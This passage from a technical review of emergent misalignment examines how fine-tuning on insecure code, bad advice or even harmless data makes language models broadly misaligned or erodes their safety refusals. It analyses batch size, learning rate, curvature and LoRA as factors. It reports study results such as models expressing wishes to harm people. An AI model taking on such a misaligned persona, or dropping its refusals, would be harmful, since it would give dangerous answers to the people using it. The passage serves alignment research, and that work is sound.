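The effect was small, with only about 2% of answers misaligned. Most of it came from two questions, and some of the others showed different patterns. Misalignment was still significant at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts little. The researchers also stored the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192 to save memory. Models with a lower loss answered in code more often, and the coherence filter tends to remove such answers, which could have produced part of the decline.

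In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared LoRA more directly with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 insecure-code examples for 750 updates with a batch size of 8. With LoRA at rank 32, 3.4% of all answers to general questions were coherent and misaligned. With full fine-tuning, the share was 0.3%, although the learning rate was twice as high.

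With bad medical advice, however, about 19% of answers were misaligned even after full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with enough capacity can learn a subtle task such as insecure code without also learning the persona, but that training on openly harmful advice produces broad misalignment anyway. Their comparison supports the idea that restricting the weights can make behaviour broader, at least for insecure code in this model. The restriction changes which solutions training can reach, so it could affect breadth even if gradient noise had no effect.

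### Large learning rates and misleading cues

Image classifiers offer a clearer test of whether training settings can change which rule a network learns. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, used images in which an easy cue usually gives the right answer. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its label in 97.5% of the training images. In another, each photograph of an object comes with a digit that matches the object's label 90% of the time. In the test images, the cue no longer reliably matches the label, so a network that relies on it does badly.

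ResNet-18 was trained until it classified every training image correctly, with one setting varied at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy for each setting.

| Setting varied | Coloured digits | Photographs paired with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72% to 92% | 24% to 47% |
| Batch size | 68% to 90% | 26% to 46% |
| Momentum | 68% to 91% | 26% to 46% |
| Radius of a version of SAM based on adaptive sharpness | 69% to 91% | 26% to 34% |

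Higher learning rates generally reduced the network's reliance on the easy cue. A higher learning rate and stronger momentum also lengthen the steps, so those two rows cannot isolate the effect of gradient noise. The batch-size row isolates it better, because reducing the batch, apparently from 100 images to 3, adds noise without changing the learning rate. Varying the batch size gave almost as wide a range of accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that noise can affect which of two rules a network learns, although the small-batch runs may also have made more updates before they fitted every image. Flatness is a less likely explanation, because the SAM variant helped much less with the photographs.

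Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that depends on the few training images that contradict the easy cue. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident while it still relies on the cue, and its loss on the contradicting images becomes very large. Suppose one image in 40 contradicts the cue, and the network scores the label suggested by the cue 2 higher than the alternative. The contradicting image then accounts for 30% of the total loss. If the gap doubles to 4, that image's share rises to 85%, and training concentrates on correcting the network's error on it.

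Purely narrow data contain no such examples, so this mechanism cannot operate. If a developer mixed in a few ordinary conversations, those conversations would contradict the broad rule, and a high learning rate would push the model towards the narrow rule. This effect is the opposite of the prediction that more noise makes behaviour broader.

### Why batch size is hard to isolate

In an online discussion of emergent misalignment, one researcher said that very small batches are sometimes needed to get the most coherent and misaligned answers. This is an anecdote, with no controlled comparison behind it. Even if the pattern is real, gradient noise may not be the cause.

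With the number of epochs fixed, a smaller batch means more updates. If noise is much stronger than the average gradient and the learning rate stays the same, the calculation behind the square-root rule for Adam implies that the distance a parameter travels along the average gradient is roughly proportional to the number of updates times the square root of the batch size.

| Batch size | Updates in one epoch of 6,000 examples | Distance along the average gradient, relative to a batch size of 128 |
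|---|---|---|
| 128 | 47 | 1 |
| 32 | 188 | 2 |
| 8 | 750 | 4 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 8 |

The random spread of the parameters grows by the same factors. A run with a batch size of 2 is therefore noisier than one with a batch size of 128, but it has also moved eight times as far towards fitting the data and will often have a lower loss. Because loss is linked to misalignment, the lower loss alone could make the model's behaviour broader.

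Comparing the two insecure-code studies could easily mislead readers about the effect of batch size. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent misalignment in models of about 30 billion parameters after 43 updates with a batch size of 128. Drake and Eberstadt found some in a model of 32 billion parameters after 750 updates with a batch size of 8. The second study had noisier gradients, but it also made about 17 times as many updates on nearly the same data, and it used a different model and test.

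Published batch sizes can also mislead, because gradient noise depends on how many examples go into each update. Rao and colleagues list a batch size of 2, but they report that five updates covered 40 examples, which is eight per update. Their program probably added up the gradients from four batches before each update, a common way to save memory.

Each simple correction has a drawback. If both runs make 750 updates, the run with a batch size of 8 goes through 6,000 examples once, while the run with a batch size of 128 goes through them 16 times. If the learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size, the two runs have similar noise, which removes the difference the experiment is meant to test. It is better to stop both runs at the same loss on new examples from the narrow domain. The runs will still differ in their number of updates, so researchers would need to vary that number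 at a fixed batch size. They would also need to adjust Adam's β₂, as Marek and colleagues did.

Differences in how well the model learns from the training data can also distort comparisons between tasks. In experiments on artificial data, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread further from tasks that the original model performed well. Such tasks might have been easier to misalign. The ratio described earlier, which adjusts for this, showed the same pattern but more weakly.

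Studies of other questions can avoid these problems by keeping the settings fixed. Domingues and colleagues used one epoch, one learning rate and one random seed for all models and datasets. This makes the datasets easier to compare but doesn't show what effect the settings have. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) did vary the batch size and found that harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20, not at the smallest size. However, it studied the loss of safety training rather than breadth.

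### Different behaviour at the same loss

Vyas and colleagues' finding that noise has little lasting effect in single-pass training does not settle the matter either. They trained their language model on web text, which covers so many subjects that two models making the same predictions on it probably behave alike on most prompts. Two models with equal loss on narrow data may still behave differently on other prompts.

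In the small model with a medical signal of strength 3, for instance, Adam and plain gradient descent both fit the training data exactly, but Adam produces a general tendency two and a half times as strong.

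## Curvature and the loss of earlier training

The small model in the previous sections could only gain a tendency to give harmful answers. A real chat model can also lose its earlier training to refuse dangerous requests and give careful advice. If fine-tuning undoes that training, the model's behaviour may change on many topics at once, even though it has not generalised from the narrow data.

In this explanation, the relevant curvature is that of the loss for the earlier behaviour around the starting model, not that of the loss for the narrow data around the solution. If the earlier loss rises steeply in the direction that fine-tuning takes, even a small change to the weights does a lot of damage to the earlier behaviour.

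### Evidence that fine-tuning undoes safety training

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that models trained on insecure code return to the behaviour they had before safety training. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code models gave similar probabilities to one answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill people, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower probability. In the deeper layers, the insecure-code model's activations had also moved back towards those of the pretrained model. But Giordani measured the activations on insecure code, which the model had just learned to write, so they are weak evidence about other topics.

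Giordani also found that insecure code and the educational version of the same code often produced opposing gradients, and took this as a sign that the insecure version works against safety training. However, the comparison first subtracts a mean gradient, and if that mean covers both datasets, the subtraction alone can create the opposition. For example, gradients of 10 and 11 become −0.5 and 0.5.

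*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) treats the loss of earlier training as a partial explanation for emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause misalignment, though far less than fine-tuning on malicious data does.

### Curvature around the starting model

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from a simple approximation. If the earlier training ended near a minimum, then for small moves:

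rise in the earlier loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

A flatter starting model should therefore forget less. To test this, Watts and colleagues pretrained language models with either SAM or AdamW and then fine-tuned them. In one comparison, models with 60 million parameters learned to write code equally well, but the loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM and by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW. Higher learning rates in pretraining also reduced forgetting. Flatness limits broad change here, whereas in the argument from gradient noise it promotes such change. The two claims are compatible because they concern different losses at different points. Watts and colleagues measured the loss on general text but did not test safety.

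*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approximation to safety. It measures curvature with the *Fisher information matrix*, F. Each entry of F is the product of two entries of the gradient of an answer's log probability, averaged over safety-related prompts and answers sampled from the starting model. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the *KL divergence* between the old and new answer distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The *sensitive subspace* is spanned by the few eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues.

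A random update would lie almost entirely outside this subspace. If 1,000 of a billion directions are sensitive, they account for, on average, a millionth of the update's squared length. Fine-tuning updates are not random, and some point into the subspace from the first step. Springer and colleagues focus on updates that start outside it and bend towards it.

A loss with two parameters shows how this can happen. Suppose x does not affect safety, y does, and the fine-tuning loss is:

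½(1 − x)² + xy + y²

Training starts at x = y = 0, where the slope in the y direction is zero, so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, the term xy creates a slope in y. Early in training, y is about −½t² after time t. If the safety loss has curvature 100 in the y direction, it rises by about 12.5 × t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the increase by about 16. This happens even without gradient noise, and a rule that blocked movement into the sensitive subspace only at the first step would not prevent it.

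Springer and colleagues state this fourth-power growth as a general law for the early part of training, but their proof does not establish it there. The terms they leave out can be of order t³, which is 100 times as large as t⁴ when t is 0.01. Any small overlap at the start also produces damage proportional to t², which dominates at first. They did not measure the bending in a language model because the calculation required too much computation.

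### The overlap score

Their experiments instead test whether the total weight change falls in sensitive directions. For each weight matrix, they compress the change into 4,096 numbers, which form a vector v, and calculate:

overlap score = vᵀFv

They estimate F from 100 safe answers, compressed in the same way. Its eigenvalues fall off sharply, as the theory requires, but 100 answers can give at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so part of this drop is guaranteed by the sample size.

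Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A language model then scored the models' answers to 520 openly harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average scores after full fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| General instructions, random selection | 2.92 | 1.76 |
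| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| General instructions, selected for their effect on safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Bad medical and financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful answers, while summaries, mathematics and random instructions scored much lower. However, the selected instructions did a lot of damage without a clearly higher overlap, and mathematics, despite its low score, made Qwen almost as harmful as bad medical advice did. The score is therefore better for separating harmful from harmless data than for predicting the damage.

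Doubling a weight change quadruples its overlap score, so a high score may mean only that the weights moved further. Springer and colleagues propose using the score to assess risk before deployment, but a developer has to finish fine-tuning to calculate it. They found no clear relation between overlap and harmfulness with LoRA, which most studies of emergent misalignment use.

The harmfulness scores measure how much refusal has weakened but do not show whether a model volunteers harmful content. Even on refusal, the evidence is mixed. Training on risky financial advice greatly weakened refusals in these two models, but Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of this in a 14-billion-parameter model.

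### LoRA and adaptive SAM as protection

Harmless fine-tuning data contain no bad behaviour to spread, so they are a cleaner test of the loss of earlier training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 refusals, until it gave no unsafe answers to their test set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 100 or 5,000 ordinary instructions, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or *adaptive SAM*, which scales SAM's uphill step to the size of each weight. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, which was 63.1% before this fine-tuning.

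| Method | Unsafe answers, 100 examples | Unsafe answers, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Adaptive SAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

LoRA and adaptive SAM both reduced the early loss of safety but allowed more unsafe answers at 5,000 examples. LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning shrank from 48.6 to 36.4 percentage points. Adaptive SAM's advantage stayed at about 18 points in this model but fell from 43 to 23 in a Qwen2.5 model with the same safety training.

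Guo and colleagues describe the loss as specific to safety. The full fine-tuning results don't fit that description well, because MMLU accuracy fell by 16 points after 100 examples and, after 5,000, was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA results support it better, since the model kept its general knowledge while its refusals weakened. The methods also differed in batch size and, for LoRA, in learning rate. All runs lasted five epochs, so training on the larger dataset involved about 50 times as many updates, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

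LoRA does not automatically avoid sensitive directions. *PLATE* (2026) reports that in a small digit-recognition experiment, some of the changes available to LoRA sharply raised the loss on digits learned earlier.

To explain the loss, Guo and colleagues measured curvature in each layer before and after fine-tuning on 100 examples. In one part of the final layer, the largest curvature rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that, because of fine-tuning, the last step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it becomes fragile.

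The rise in curvature could also result from lost refusals. Guo and colleagues calculated curvature from gradients on fixed refusal texts, and these gradients grow when the model assigns refusal a lower probability. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 99% to 96.7%, it rises about 11-fold. Lost refusals would not explain why curvature fell in the middle layers.

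There is better evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. Refusal words continued to gain strength through its later layers, although compliant words gained more. After the 100-example runs, training on only 10 safety examples restored refusals. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words. But this doesn't show where the difference between the models arose, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word.

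### Fast and slow forgetting

A model can stop showing a behaviour long before it loses the underlying ability. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in the text they produced, but they could interpret those rules for much longer.

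Gradient noise appears to slow the loss of earlier training. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every update. After k updates, a weight has moved about kη if the changes all have the same sign, but typically only η√k if their signs are random. At a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 consistent updates or 10,000 random ones. Halving the rate doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

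Luo and colleagues found this pattern at three learning rates. Models stopped using the missing rules after a time proportional to 1/η, and their internal representations decayed after a time proportional to 1/η². When the loss was modified to remove most of the consistent push after the behaviour had gone, the representations still decayed on the same schedule. A model trained on English and French stopped producing French well before 100 updates of English-only training, and its representations of French deteriorated later.

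This is a direct way for noise to cause broad change, and it doesn't require flat minima. But a smaller batch might not make each step more damaging, because Adam's steps stay about the same size when noise dominates. It would mainly add steps per epoch. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in short runs, with 43 updates per epoch. These runs look more like the fast stage, though the number of updates in each stage depends on the model and the learning rate.

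Other work also links forgetting to the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on forgetting per step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the mini-batch loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that lower learning rates can reduce forgetting but require many more steps, and that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting.

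### How alignment changes over training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how alignment changes at each step. Let S be the probability of an aligned answer. In their simplest case, where training on one word does not affect any other, the change is:

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

The *drive* depends on whether the training data resemble the model's aligned or misaligned answers. The *rebound* comes from the model's own current predictions, which training pushes down to make room for new ones:

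rebound = (1 − S) × concentration of misaligned answers − S × concentration of aligned answers

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words within each group of answers. It is 1 if every aligned answer starts with the same word and 0.1 if ten openings are equally common. If S is 0.9 and the misaligned answers have a concentration of 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 when all aligned answers start with the same word and −0.08 when they have ten equally common openings. Safety training that teaches one stock refusal should therefore be easier to undo than training that teaches varied refusals.

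Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety data, ranging from a fixed refusal template to answers in varied styles. Models trained on the less varied sets lost their safety faster, even when the later data were ordinary instructions. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the results support the direction of the prediction but not the formula.

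The rebound depends only on current answers, not on the pretrained model, so it can undo misalignment as well as alignment. When Huang and colleagues trained models on misaligned answers and then on good ones, misalignment fell within a few steps. Differences in answer length could explain part of this speed, as they did in Rao and colleagues' experiment.

The misaligned training still had a lasting effect. After the good answers had brought misalignment back to its original level, a second round of bad data made models misaligned again faster if their first round had been longer. Quick recovery after training on good answers therefore does not show that a model has returned to its original state.

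### Telling loss from spread

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer every request and was never trained to refuse harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, but it was not generally misaligned. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became highly misaligned, much like the safety-trained version. Loss of refusal training can't explain this, because the model never had any. It could still have lost some of its training as a helpful assistant.

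The kind of misbehaviour also matters. Harmful replies to harmless questions are better evidence that behaviour learned from the narrow data has spread than that the model has lost its refusals, especially when refusal rates hardly fall, as in Domingues and colleagues' models.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues for a new disposition, partly because the fine-tuned models keep their general abilities. But models can keep these abilities and still lose earlier training: Guo and colleagues' LoRA models kept their general knowledge but lost refusals.

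Matched controls help to rule out general damage. If any movement of the weights were enough to erase safety training, fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts should erase it too, yet Domingues and colleagues' controls showed almost no shift. But harmful answers might counteract the earlier training while good answers reinforce it, so the controls do not fully rule out the loss of that training. Researchers should also check that the two runs moved the weights equally far.

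If fine-tuning returns a model to its pretrained state, the fine-tuned and pretrained models should misbehave on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' scores question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for roughly 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores. On 320 questions about harmfulness, the typical scores of all seven fine-tuned models differed from those of the pretrained model. Some old behaviour may return, but the fine-tuning data also affect how the model behaves.

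Saxena's models are the hardest to explain by a general loss of earlier training, because they misbehaved mostly when a prompt contained the formatting instruction from training. Their earlier training evidently still worked on most ordinary prompts. If the models lost their safety training only when the instruction appeared, they would give the same answers as if they had learned a new behaviour triggered by the instruction.
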